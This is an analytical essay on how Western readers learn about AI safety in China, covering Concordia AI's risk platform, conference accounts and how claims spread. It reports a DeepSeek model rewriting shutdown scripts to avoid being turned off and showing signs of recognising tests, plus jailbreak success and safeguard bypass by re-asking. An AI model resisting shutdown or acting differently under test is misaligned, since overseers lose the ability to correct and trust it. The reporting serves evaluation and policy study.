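For expert opinion, *The State of AI Safety in China* relies on public statements rather than a survey. It cites Chinese participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings with Western scientists. They agreed on red lines for AI, including seeking power, deceiving people and copying or improving itself autonomously. It also names three well-known figures, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee. All three wanted companies to reserve a minimum share of staff or funding for safety, and they suggested between 10 and 20 percent,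 whereas participants in the dialogues called for at least a third of research budgets.

These proposals are specific and demanding, so they are more informative than general expressions of concern. But Concordia AI describes the people behind the joint statement as a small, influential group, and statements can't show how many of their colleagues agree. Researchers could ask every Chinese author at a major machine-learning conference the same survey questions. Surveying only the anchor authors in Concordia AI's database would be easier, but those authors have already chosen to work on safety.

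### How the Risk Monitoring Platform scores models

Concordia AI also tests models itself. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform launched with a report on the third quarter of 2025 that covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The launch post, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

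The platform runs existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Some measure what a model can do and others whether it behaves safely, as in these examples from the first report:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
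| CyBench | Solving hacking challenges | Top score rose from 25 to 40 |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of requests; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

Each model gets a Capability Score and a Safety Score from such results, and a Risk Index reflects both. A simplified index, used here for illustration and not Concordia AI's own formula, multiplies a model's capability by how far it falls short of perfect safety. A model with a capability of 40 and a safety score of 60 out of 100 gets 40 × 0.4, or 16. If its successor reaches a capability of 60 with the same safety score, the index rises 50 percent to 24. A much more capable model, with a capability of 80 and a safety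 score of 90, gets only 8.

In the first report, the highest Risk Index that any model had reached rose over a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. This running maximum can never fall, even if most developers improve, so it is a poor measure of how Chinese developers are doing as a group. It is still a sensible measure of catastrophic misuse, because an attacker can choose the most dangerous model available.

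The results for individual model families don't divide neatly by country. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices. The cyber, biological and chemical risk indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell, while the biological risk index of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply. For loss of control, the sharp increase highlighted in the launch post was in an American family, xAI's Grok.

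The platform's evidence on loss of control is also less direct than its evidence on misuse. Testers can easily ask a model for help with a pathogen and record whether it refuses, but creating a realistic situation in which a model could escape its operators is much harder. Concordia AI therefore treats dishonesty as an early warning sign, reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. This is reasonable, but a model that lies on a questionnaire won't necessarily resist being switched off.

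### Misuse and loss of control in 2026

This difference affects how to interpret Concordia AI's finding that, in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. One explanation is that developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can add filters, but have no equally simple fix for deception. The benchmarks for loss of control are also so indirect that they may not detect progress.

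Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found something similar on misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and reports that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other, though the institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. The institute also reported that models were improving at some of the skills they would need to evade human control. But the report covers frontier AI in general, so it can't confirm Concordia AI's results for any particular Chinese company.

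On 19 July 2026, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In an update on 12 August, it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as several models crossed a key threshold. The first report had found much smaller increases, of 17 to 50 percent over a whole year. Because the jump came so soon after the new version, it may reflect more dangerous models, a new way of scoring them, or both. Readers would need version 2.0 scores for the old models to distinguish these effects. If the index rises in steps at thresholds, a small improvement in a model's abilities could also produce a large jump.

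### Testing DeepSeek

In November 2026 Concordia AI also published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, an in-depth safety evaluation commissioned by DeepSeek. It compares the model with its April predecessor and with recent models from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), Moonshot AI and OpenAI. It adds harmful manipulation to the platform's four kinds of risk.

Concordia AI found the model's dangerous abilities weaker than those of the best models in all five areas. The model could help someone find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It exceeded human baselines on selected biology tests and might help with laboratory problems. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses stronger language, calling China's advanced AI "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security".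 The two assessments are compatible, because a model can be weaker than the best models and still pose a serious threat.

The safeguards had improved since April but were still easy to weaken. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, such as filters placed around the model, restored 18 to 47 points and helped most with biological risks. But DeepSeek's model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it without these guardrails.

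On loss of control, Concordia AI reported that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods. However, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Concordia AI urged caution about these figures because the model often showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, or may treat the situation as a game. This could also affect the platform's wider finding about stagnation.

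Concordia AI says that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek could not change the findings, and that the fee did not depend on them. These are good terms, and the report includes results unfavorable to DeepSeek. But Concordia AI also works with Z.AI, one of the companies whose models it used for comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has three contributors from Z.AI and five from Concordia AI, three of whom also worked on the DeepSeek evaluation. This connection makes outside checks more valuable, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

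CAICT, which ran the tests of coding models, is a second Chinese evaluator. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that CAICT had invited companies to register for its 2026 evaluations. Companies that expect poor results may not register, whereas Concordia AI's platform covers both American and Chinese developers.

In 2025, the China Media Project asked Chinese chatbots dangerous questions rather than political ones. Its *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max both gave instructions for making poisons, explosives and a biological agent. The testers used a simple jailbreak that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier but no longer did. They also cited DeepSeek's own technical papers, which report that jailbreaks succeeded up to three times as often on its model as on comparable ones from Alibaba, Anthropic and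 OpenAI. The test was informal, but it supports the platform's finding that only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 against jailbreaks.

UK AISI provides a more independent check on DeepSeek, because it is a foreign government body with its own testers. In July 2026, ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* reported the institute's finding that users could get around DeepSeek's safeguards on cybersecurity just by asking again. This must concern an earlier version than the one Concordia AI evaluated, so it can't confirm the later scores. It is consistent with Concordia AI's broader conclusion that DeepSeek's safeguards fail under pressure, and suggests that getting around them may not take much skill. The institute's result doesn't cover the rewritten shutdown scripts, where a second opinion would be most useful because Concordia AI itself warned about test awareness in that part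 of its evaluation.

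## First-hand contact: conferences, visits and joint work

Analysts who travel to China can question the people behind the papers and test scores. Many go to WAIC, but what they learn there depends heavily on which sessions they can attend and who agrees to talk to them. Concordia AI has better access than most foreign visitors, but it also organizes some of the events and helps write some of the documents it reports on.

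### Two accounts of WAIC 2025

For *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Graham Webster of DigiChina just after he returned from nine days in China, where he had attended the conference. Webster described one building full of robots, server racks and company stalls, and another full of panel discussions. He thought that people who talk about AI in China are more likely than Americans to mean better factories and power systems, and less likely to mention catastrophe. Misuse of models to make harmful biological material was a hot topic in Shanghai, but he knew of nothing in Chinese regulation that seriously considered an existential threat from superintelligence.

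Webster also warned about the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence. The usual Chinese term translates back into English as "general-purpose" AI. Some people who use it, apparently including the head of DeepSeek, mean a machine that can do everything, while others just mean a language model they can use for many different jobs. A safety reader who finds "AGI" in a translated speech may therefore wrongly assume the speaker has hopes or fears about superintelligence. Webster advised asking people what they mean, which visitors can do in person.

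Several people told Webster they expected American models to be the "canary in the coal mine", because American companies were further ahead and would run into the dangers first. This attitude would be hard to find in a regulation or a safety pledge, and it could explain why someone who takes a risk seriously still puts off preparing for it. Webster didn't say who these people were, so his listeners can't tell whether they were engineers, officials or academics.

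Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) covers the same conference and focuses on safety. Webster could not get into the opening session, where Premier Li Qiang spoke, but Concordia AI's staff could. They reported that Li's full remarks, which the government did not publish, went into more depth on some topics than the official summary, but they did not say what he had added.

Concordia AI's staff also knew which speakers to watch. Zheng Nanning, a senior scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that systems that run their own training could develop beyond human control. The warning took up one slide of a talk about something else, and many visitors would have missed it. Concordia AI considered it notable because Zheng had not spoken publicly about frontier risk before. Its staff also noticed an official from China's main economic planning agency saying that the institutions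 behind CnAISDA had set it up with government support, which no official had publicly confirmed until then.

The two accounts differ partly because the conference is so large. WAIC 2025 had more than 100 smaller forums, and Concordia AI counted 16 on AI safety and governance, one more than in 2024, so how much visitors heard about safety depended on which sessions they chose. Webster and Concordia AI also came with different interests. Webster calls himself agnostic about existential risk and described stories of an escaped superintelligence as "fun sci-fi stuff", while Concordia AI's staff work on such risks. The two accounts are compatible, since a scientist can warn about loss of control at a conference without any regulator having acted on it.

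### Disagreement among visitors in 2026

Three of the four contributors to the collection by Graylin and colleagues went to WAIC a year later and formed different impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. He found that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse received comparatively little attention, and that loss of control was largely absent from the leading laboratories' priorities. He therefore expected proposals about loss of control to make no progress, but saw better prospects for cooperation against people who might use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological or chemical weapons.

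Paul Triolo, who had also attended in 2025, saw a major evolution in thinking about safety. He believed that China had largely settled whether it needed dedicated institutions for frontier AI. In his description, Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for evaluating advanced models, while researchers in Beijing, at Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi's institute, work out which risks to evaluate. He considered Xi Jinping's remarks on safety at the conference groundbreaking, and quoted an unnamed "leading AI safety researcher" who joked that they "could have been written by me". In a *Forum* on the same speech, DigiChina's editors gave more weight to diplomacy, describing the conference as a venue for Beijing to pitch its own model of global AI development.

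Graylin and Triolo probably disagree in large part because they met different people. Graylin relied on people at the laboratories and near the regulators, while Triolo relied on safety panels, closed meetings and the conversations around them. Each also conceded part of the other's case. Graylin noticed that some safety institutions were paying more attention to loss of control. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings affected whether regulators approved them. China's safety institutions may well be improving quickly even though companies can mostly ignore them.

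Graylin and Triolo still disagree about what this means for foreign governments. If Graylin is right, a foreign official who opens a meeting by raising loss of control will waste it, whereas Triolo's view implies that the official will find well-prepared people to talk to. The CAC's warning about loss of control that September suggested that Graylin had underestimated the regulator's interest, though the CAC did not turn the warning into a requirement.

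A third visitor, Ran Guo, went to forums on data and health and a university workshop on AI safety and security. Guo's strongest impression was that many people in China approach AI governance through data policy, and that the shortage of high-quality datasets came up repeatedly in industry sessions. Kristy Loke, the collection's fourth contributor, argued that Xi's description of AI risks overlaps with Western concerns. The editors don't list Loke among those who travelled to Shanghai, so this is a reading of the speech and doesn't corroborate Triolo's eyewitness account.

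### Concordia AI's forum

Concordia AI has run its own safety forum at WAIC in at least three consecutive years. Concordia AI (2024) reported that the speakers in July 2024 included Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. The 2026 forum brought together more than 20 experts and policymakers on the morning of 19 July, according to People's Daily Online's *AIセキュリティガバナンスの成果が上海で発表* (2026). They included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University.

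As host, Concordia AI can question people whom foreign visitors may struggle to meet. But it also chooses the speakers and topics. A full programme on frontier risk shows that Concordia AI can attract prominent people willing to discuss the subject in public, but it doesn't show how common their views are. Concordia AI's count of all the safety forums at the conference is better evidence of that.

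Foreign and Chinese readers could also get different ideas of what the 2026 forum was about. Concordia AI's English summary named open-weight models, recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve themselves) and global governance in its headline. Economic Information Daily's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026), on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, focused on the reliability of AI agents. Its reporter quoted Bengio's warning that safeguards might not keep up with capabilities, and a hotel-robot maker whose customers want to know why a machine made a particular decision. The article mentioned loss of control only in a list of the five risks that Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers.

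Concordia AI's English name for the forum uses the word "safety", while People's Daily Online used the Japanese word for "security". Both are defensible translations of the Chinese word *anquan*, but a Japanese reader might have expected a meeting about cybersecurity.

Concordia AI also used the forum to release its own work. Economic Information Daily reported that version 2.0 of the monitoring platform covered more than 80 models from 16 companies and included harmful manipulation among its five risks. Concordia AI and its partners also asked for comments on a draft report about responding to emergencies caused by frontier AI. In the same week, Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, quoted Brian Tse as an expert on AI safety discussions in China, which he is well placed to describe but also helps organize.

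Concordia AI partly separates these roles on its website by listing "Our Work" apart from its "Regular Briefs". But a post on 17 July 2026 both announced Xi's attendance at the conference and invited readers to Concordia AI's own event.

### The framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory

In addition to hosting events, Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory at WAIC 2025. The framework is a guideline for developers on managing severe risks from general-purpose models. According to Concordia AI's summary, it covers risk identification and analysis, risk thresholds, model evaluation, risk reduction, and governance.

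The authors proposed red lines, which models should not cross, and early warning indicators, which should alert developers before a model reaches one. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion and manipulation. They also cover four dangers related to loss of control:

- AI systems that carry out AI research and development without adequate human control
- strategic deception and scheming
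- self-replication
- collusion

The framework is much more specific than the Chinese companies' pledge of December 2024, which set no red lines and didn't mention weapons. Concordia AI's technical staff also contributed to a companion technical report, in which researchers tested 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed the red lines or reached the early warning indicators. Concordia AI calls the framework China's first comprehensive one for severe risks from general-purpose AI, but it is only a guideline, so even developers who agree with it don't have to change anything.

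Concordia AI disclosed in its newsletter that it co-authored the framework, and its editors listed the framework again at the end among the reports they are proud of. They did not repeat the disclosure in the "Implications" paragraph, where they presented the framework as a sign that Shanghai AI Laboratory was putting its director's ideas about safety into practice and noted that it resembled frontier safety frameworks elsewhere.

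Concordia AI studies foreign safety practice and explains it to Chinese organizations, so the framework it helped write was likely to look familiar to foreigners. A reader who quoted only that paragraph could miss this and take the resemblance as independent evidence that Chinese and Western developers are converging. The laboratory, a state-backed institute, put its name to red lines on self-replication and deception and presented the tests as part of its own safety programme. That conduct is better evidence of convergence, though evidence that it had delayed or changed a model because of a red line would be stronger still.

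Joint statements by scientists raise a similar problem. Tse signed the "Shanghai Consensus", a July 2025 statement in which Chinese and foreign experts warned that future AI systems might deceive people and escape their control. Concordia AI mentioned his signature in its newsletter and concluded that the meeting reflected a growing consensus among leading experts. That may be right, but Concordia AI was describing a consensus it had joined.

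The same people also appear at several events. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on AI safety, lists Tse, Bengio, Zhou and Xue as members of its steering committee. All four also took part in Concordia AI's forum at WAIC that July. Sören Mindermann, one of the report's two lead writers, spoke at Shanghai AI Laboratory's WAIC forum the same week. A safety reader who treated the report and the two forums as three separate signs of agreement would be counting some of the same people more than once.

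### The autumn 2026 visits to the United States

Concordia AI also presents its interpretations to Western developers in person. In October 2026 its staff visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Politico reported the visit on 18 November, and *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) summarized that report the same day. Concordia AI also met technology companies in New York and Washington, appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the United Nations General Assembly. Google DeepMind had joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

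Tse and Kwan Yee Ng said that the meetings covered Chinese AI research, safety concerns and a possible international effort to slow the development of more powerful systems. According to Ng, American researchers were particularly interested in whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. They also wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Maxwell does not say how Tse and Ng answered these questions.

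Concordia AI's staff work with Chinese companies and scientists, so they can describe what those people say in private and what they have changed in their laboratories. They are much less well placed to say whether the companies take safety seriously. Concordia AI has DeepSeek as a client and has worked with Z.AI, and it may find it awkward to tell a foreign competitor that companies like these don't.

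China's leaders would decide whether the country slows down. Ng and Tse can explain what officials have said and what might make a deal attractive, but they can't commit the government to anything. Their answer would be a forecast, and someone in Washington who follows the same documents could make a competing one. The American researchers may have asked them anyway because few other people from Beijing were available.

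Such visits are politically delicate. Maxwell notes that the United States and nine allies had just signed an agreement to secure the AI supply chain against China, and that two Republican lawmakers had reportedly opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. A Beijing organization that briefs American laboratories can therefore expect accusations of state influence, whatever it tells them. Publishing the slides would help, because outsiders could compare what OpenAI's staff heard with what Concordia AI writes in its newsletter.

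### Public speech and private meetings

Speakers at official events in China can say quite alarming things about frontier AI. *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (Long and Wang, 2026) covers Shanghai AI Laboratory's forum at WAIC 2026, held under the science ministry's guidance. Gao Xinbo, a Chinese university president, said patches and guardrails no longer worked against systems that could find their blind spots and deceive people strategically. Mindermann recommended removing the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from training data and having cloud providers check who was using high-risk capabilities. Jeff Wu, an independent researcher, favoured open source in principle but said some knowledge was too dangerous to spread.

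These are real disagreements about open models, in which Beijing has strong commercial and diplomatic interests. But nobody in the newspaper's account criticized a Chinese regulator or mentioned political censorship. The speakers may have avoided these subjects, or the reporters may have left them out, and a reader would need a recording to know which. Foreign guests also have less control over how the Chinese press uses their attendance, as the title of Xinhua's *Experts hail world AI conference as key platform for inclusive global cooperation* (2026) suggests.

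People can be franker in private meetings, but the public learns less from them. At WAIC 2025, Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment were among the hosts of a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. It ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. In July 2026, CnAISDA organized a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026), a co-host. An analyst who attends such a meeting may leave with a much better idea of what Chinese experts think, but can't show readers the evidence.

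Some analysts can't get a meeting at all. In July 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reported that Chinese technology companies had refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress. Leaders of Chinese laboratories were talking to Graylin at about the same time. Companies can choose which Americans to talk to, and those who write for a friendly or neutral audience probably have better access than those who write for a sceptical one. An analyst who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks for it.

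Chinese companies also have messages for Washington. Several of Graylin's contacts argued that American chip restrictions make AI less safe, because laboratories with less computing power have less to spare for testing. This is plausible, but companies that want more chips have an interest in saying it. His contacts' most frequent request was for the United States to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. A reader could check the safety argument by seeing whether Chinese companies with plenty of computing power publish more safety tests than those without.

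### Checking a first-hand claim

Readers can verify much of what was said in public. For CnAISDA's safety session at WAIC 2025, Concordia AI linked to the agenda, a summary and a full recording, so anyone who doubts its account of a speech can check the recording, with machine translation if necessary. Chinese press reports are a useful second source, even when less detailed, because their reporters write for a different audience.

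Private conversations are harder to check, so readers rely on the interpreter to separate what happened from what probably happened. Concordia AI did this well in its account of Geoffrey Hinton's July 2025 meetings with Shanghai's Party secretary and a vice minister of science. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, often warns about loss of control. The official accounts mentioned safety but didn't say which risks were discussed. Concordia AI told its readers this, and added that Hinton had probably raised loss of control, since he had spoken about it publicly at the conference. A less careful writer might have reported as fact that Chinese leaders had discussed loss of control with him.

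Readers can also check what visitors heard against later events. The laboratory leaders whom Graylin met said they faced no government pressure to stop releasing open-weight models. That same month, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin offered three explanations: the laboratories didn't know yet, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed models. By 29 October, Concordia AI was telling its readers that China's new AI export controls did not mean the end of open-weight models. That best fits the third explanation, though the laboratory leaders may also not have known about the plan when Graylin met them.

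## How the interpretations spread among Western safety readers

Most Western safety readers learn of the interpreters' findings second-hand. Concordia AI advertised "over 1,000 subscribers" in an archived April 2025 newsletter, far fewer than the 14,000 or more that ChinaFile reports for ChinAI. The same material reaches many more people through memos, opinion pieces and podcasts by others, usually with fewer caveats. The interpreters had already left some of those caveats out of their own headlines.

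### MIRI's memo of promising signals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone and wants an international agreement to stop anyone from building it. Because such an agreement would need China's participation, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo, compiles statements by Chinese officials and scientists who say they want to coordinate. Three of its 17 footnotes cite the interpreters DigiChina, Carnegie and Concordia AI.

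The DigiChina footnote cites the translation of China's 2017 national AI plan to support the memo's opening claim that Beijing has "consistently signaled" its readiness to take part in governing AI worldwide since 2017 or earlier. The plan does discuss international cooperation, but its main aim is to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. A document from 2017 also can't show whether the signals have been consistent since then.

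The Carnegie footnote concerns CnAISDA, which Singer and colleagues called China's "self-described counterpart" to foreign AI safety institutes. Concordia AI had written that it was "framed as" one. In the memo it is simply "China's own AI safety institute". Someone who read only the memo would not learn that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad, or that it showed no sign of testing models as the British institute does. Carnegie is partly responsible, because it wrote in its paper's title that Chinese thinkers "built their own AI safety institute".

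MIRI's memo also dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months too late, possibly because Carnegie published its paper that month. The memo then quotes a warning about deceptive AI that Andrew Yao gave "not long after" the founding. The correct date makes the warning look less like part of CnAISDA's launch.

The most important caveat that was lost concerns the Party's third plenum. MIRI quotes a 2024 article in *The Economist*, which described the plenum as Xi's "clearest signal yet that he takes the doomers' concerns seriously". Singer and colleagues noted that the plenum's decision did not specify the risks, in a paper that MIRI cites elsewhere in the same memo.

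MIRI used an interview from Concordia AI in which Zeng Yi predicts that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. Zeng is the subject of two of the memo's 11 entries and appears in a third as one of CnAISDA's leaders. He has worried about extinction for years, so these entries are much better evidence of his own views than of how many people in China share them.

MIRI says it was collecting signs of willingness, so its list need not be balanced, but anyone using it to judge the prospects of a treaty would also want the less promising signals. One is the "medium-to-low" ranking that CAICT, a state think tank, gave loss of control, which AI Safety in China had included in its key takeaways four months earlier.

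### Jack Clark's headline

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, writes *Import AI*, a widely read newsletter on AI research. In issue 422, Clark (2025) seems to make one claim at three different strengths. The headline was "China cares about the same safety risks as us". In the introduction to the item, he wrote that scientists at one Shanghai laboratory had similar findings to Western researchers. He concluded that there is "some agreement" among Chinese and Western researchers about what to study. The conclusion is well supported, but in the headline Clark presents a choice of research topics as the concern of a whole country.

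The item covered a single report, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Clark left out two of its experiments, on lying under pressure and on deliberate underperformance, because he thought they mostly measured flattery and obedience to prompts. He also found it notable that the laboratory had not tested whether models follow Party doctrine, a test many Chinese companies run.

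Clark's summary is more alarming than the original on one point. He wrote that models were "beginning to show signs of life" on capabilities including AI research, self-replication and deception. According to the laboratory's abstract, no model had reached even the early-warning line for uncontrolled AI research, and only certain reasoning models had reached it for self-replication or deception. Further down, Clark called the results on AI research and self-replication encouraging.

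Clark was most struck by the report's familiarity. He saw "almost a 1:1 overlap" between its risks and those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe when they release models. Part of the explanation, which his item does not give, is that the laboratory took its approach from the framework it had written with Concordia AI, whose staff know Western practice well and also contributed to the report. The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), thanks Concordia AI for the earlier collaboration. Clark does mention that one of the experiments reused a set-up from his own company and Redwood Research, an American safety group.

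The overlap is therefore partly evidence that ideas travel, which is weaker than two groups reaching the same list of dangers separately would be.

Alex Colville then criticized the headline, "China cares about the same safety risks as us", in an article for the China Media Project, arguing that the standards Chinese chatbots must pass are "worlds away" from what people like Clark mean by safety. This is a fair criticism of the headline but a less effective one of the item beneath it, where Clark himself had noticed that the political tests were missing.

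### Tse's article and the podcasts

Tse (2025) set out the enthusiasts' case in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, published in *Time* that August. He wrote that the Chinese government's emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, that regulators assess generative AI before release, and that they had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. He also wrote that China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years. He linked to Concordia AI's own annual report for that claim and for the statement that AI safety had become a political priority.

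Most of this evidence concerns *anquan* in the broad sense. The pre-release assessments deal mainly with the generative AI standard's 31 risks, which do not include loss of control. The counts of removed products and of standards do not show what was wrong with the products or what the standards cover. An American who takes "AI safety" to mean frontier risk will probably treat all this evidence as being about frontier risk.

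In *Time*, Tse quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's comparison of safety to a car's brakes and went straight on to say that for Chinese leaders safety "isn't a constraint; it's a prerequisite." Concordia AI had been more careful in its newsletter, conceding that the speech fitted China's usual complaints about export controls. Tse's opinion piece had less room for caveats, but probably reached many more readers.

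Tse and Kwan Yee Ng had already made this case in May 2024, before the article, on a podcast episode called *The State of AI Safety in China*, the same title as Concordia AI's report. The host was the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a New York non-profit unconnected with the think tank where Sheehan and Singer work. Ng began by asking how much China cares about frontier risks and whether it will take meaningful action. In its summary of the episode, the Council wrote that the Chinese government and AI community are "well-aware of the risks" and working on them, and that international coordination is "therefore quite possible". Awareness is a weak basis for that conclusion, since two governments can both understand a danger and still distrust each other too much to cooperate.

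In autumn 2025 Nathan Labenz interviewed Tse for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* and concluded that, to a first approximation, the two countries' AI communities are alike and want similar things. He acknowledged that he had never been to China, was not an expert on it, and had heard nothing that ruled out a hidden agenda. He also concluded that people who cite China to justify their own haste should have to prove their case.

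As the interpretations spread, they lost more accuracy in the details than in the general tone. Labenz spoke of national safety standards that "explicitly address catastrophic risks including loss of control". That describes the voluntary guidance framework published by the standards committee TC260, not the national standard that regulators use for chatbots. He also took China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H20 chips as a sign that it was not racing. But a government that is racing might also refuse them in order to build its own chip industry, and Xi had called for self-reliance in AI hardware that April.

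### A call for talks before the Beijing summit

A week before Trump met Xi in May 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) published *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* on the website Tech Policy Press. They urged the two governments to start a dialogue on AI risks and argued that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had made talks urgent. To show that China might be ready, they cited Matt Sheehan, paraphrasing him as saying that China "now seems to be taking AI risks more seriously" because a technical committee had published updated guidance with a realistic assessment of the weaknesses of Chinese models.

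MacCarthy and Schonander kept the hedges, saying China "might" be ready and "seems" more serious, but left out Sheehan's reasons for doubt. The guidance is probably version 2.0 of TC260's framework. Sheehan and Singer had cautioned that it was not binding and that Beijing still gave development more weight than risk.

The article also gives the convergence reading without a source. MacCarthy and Schonander state that experts in both countries "already share a very general understanding" of harmful uses and reasonable countermeasures. Apparently they could treat this as common knowledge after two years of articles about convergence. But they call China's open models riskier than American ones and cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused requests about biological weapons less reliably.

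Two months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that improvement in each country matters far more than agreement between the two to do the same things. This recommendation was less ambitious than some calls for a joint approach.

### Uses that support caution

The interpreters' work has also helped people who doubt that China would keep its promises. The campaign group Control.AI has proposed a treaty plan, *A Narrow Path*, that begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Independent national regulators would enforce it and could shut down training runs or dissolve companies. A critique written for a policy sprint run by Apart Research, an AI safety organization, raised the question of how this would work in a one-party state.

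The critique relies on Concordia AI's 2025 annual report, which Tse also linked to in *Time*. According to the report, Chinese regulators enforce AI rules in campaigns, and enforcement remains "selective and uneven". The critic infers that regulators who cannot consistently enforce national law would struggle to enforce a treaty. Local officials might protect a laboratory that brings growth and prestige, as officials in some northern provinces under-reported pollution in the 2010s until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A company might train several models below the treaty's computing threshold and merge them later. The leadership might also leave the treaty once China could make its own advanced chips.

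Most of the critic's argument goes well beyond Concordia AI's remark about enforcement, which shows that cautious arguments can stretch a source as easily as hopeful ones. The critic does not conclude that a treaty is hopeless, and points out that China's civil nuclear industry accepts international inspections. In Tse's *Time* article, the removal of 3,500 products looks like proof of seriousness, but someone who has just read about campaigns will see it as another campaign.

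A September 2026 column republished by Jewish World Review criticized Chinese companies using Concordia AI's figures, which showed that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the past year. The columnist argued that Beijing should demand more from its own industry before helping to set global rules. Labenz, who has since visited China, used Concordia AI's risk scores in a similar way. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to jailbreak, that Google's and xAI's are easier, and that Chinese models are easier still. FAR.AI, an American safety organization, found the same order in its own work on jailbreaks. This is one of the better cases of corroboration because neither organization was quoting the other.

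Military readers also use translations. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a research body of the US Air Force, recommended DigiChina to its own community as "of great use to the China research community". It linked to eight of the project's translations and, with permission, reposted the 2017 national AI plan, which it thought particularly relevant to its readers. MIRI cites the same translation as the first sign that China wants to cooperate. Both organizations used an accurate translation of a long plan that covers international governance and national strength, and each found the passages it was looking for.

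### Several citations, one source

The people who translate, recommend, review and cite this material often know one another. Gabriel Wagner, Saad Siddiqui, Sarah Godek and Sarah Weiler compiled the 2025 reading list on China and AI, where many newcomers to the subject start. They thanked Oliver Guest, Jason Zhou and Jeffrey Ding for comments. Guest co-wrote Carnegie's paper on CnAISDA, and Zhou took part in DigiChina's forum on the unofficial draft AI law. The list recommends that forum, a paper by Guest on Beijing's AI policy, several items by Ding, one by Siddiqui and many by Concordia AI, whose newsletter Wagner writes for.

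None of this is improper, because in a field this small a list that left out its compilers' colleagues would be a poor one. But the list is not an outside check on the people it recommends. It does include advocates of racing China and a congressional report hostile to DeepSeek, and its compilers warn people who don't read Chinese against forming very strong views from a few English sources.

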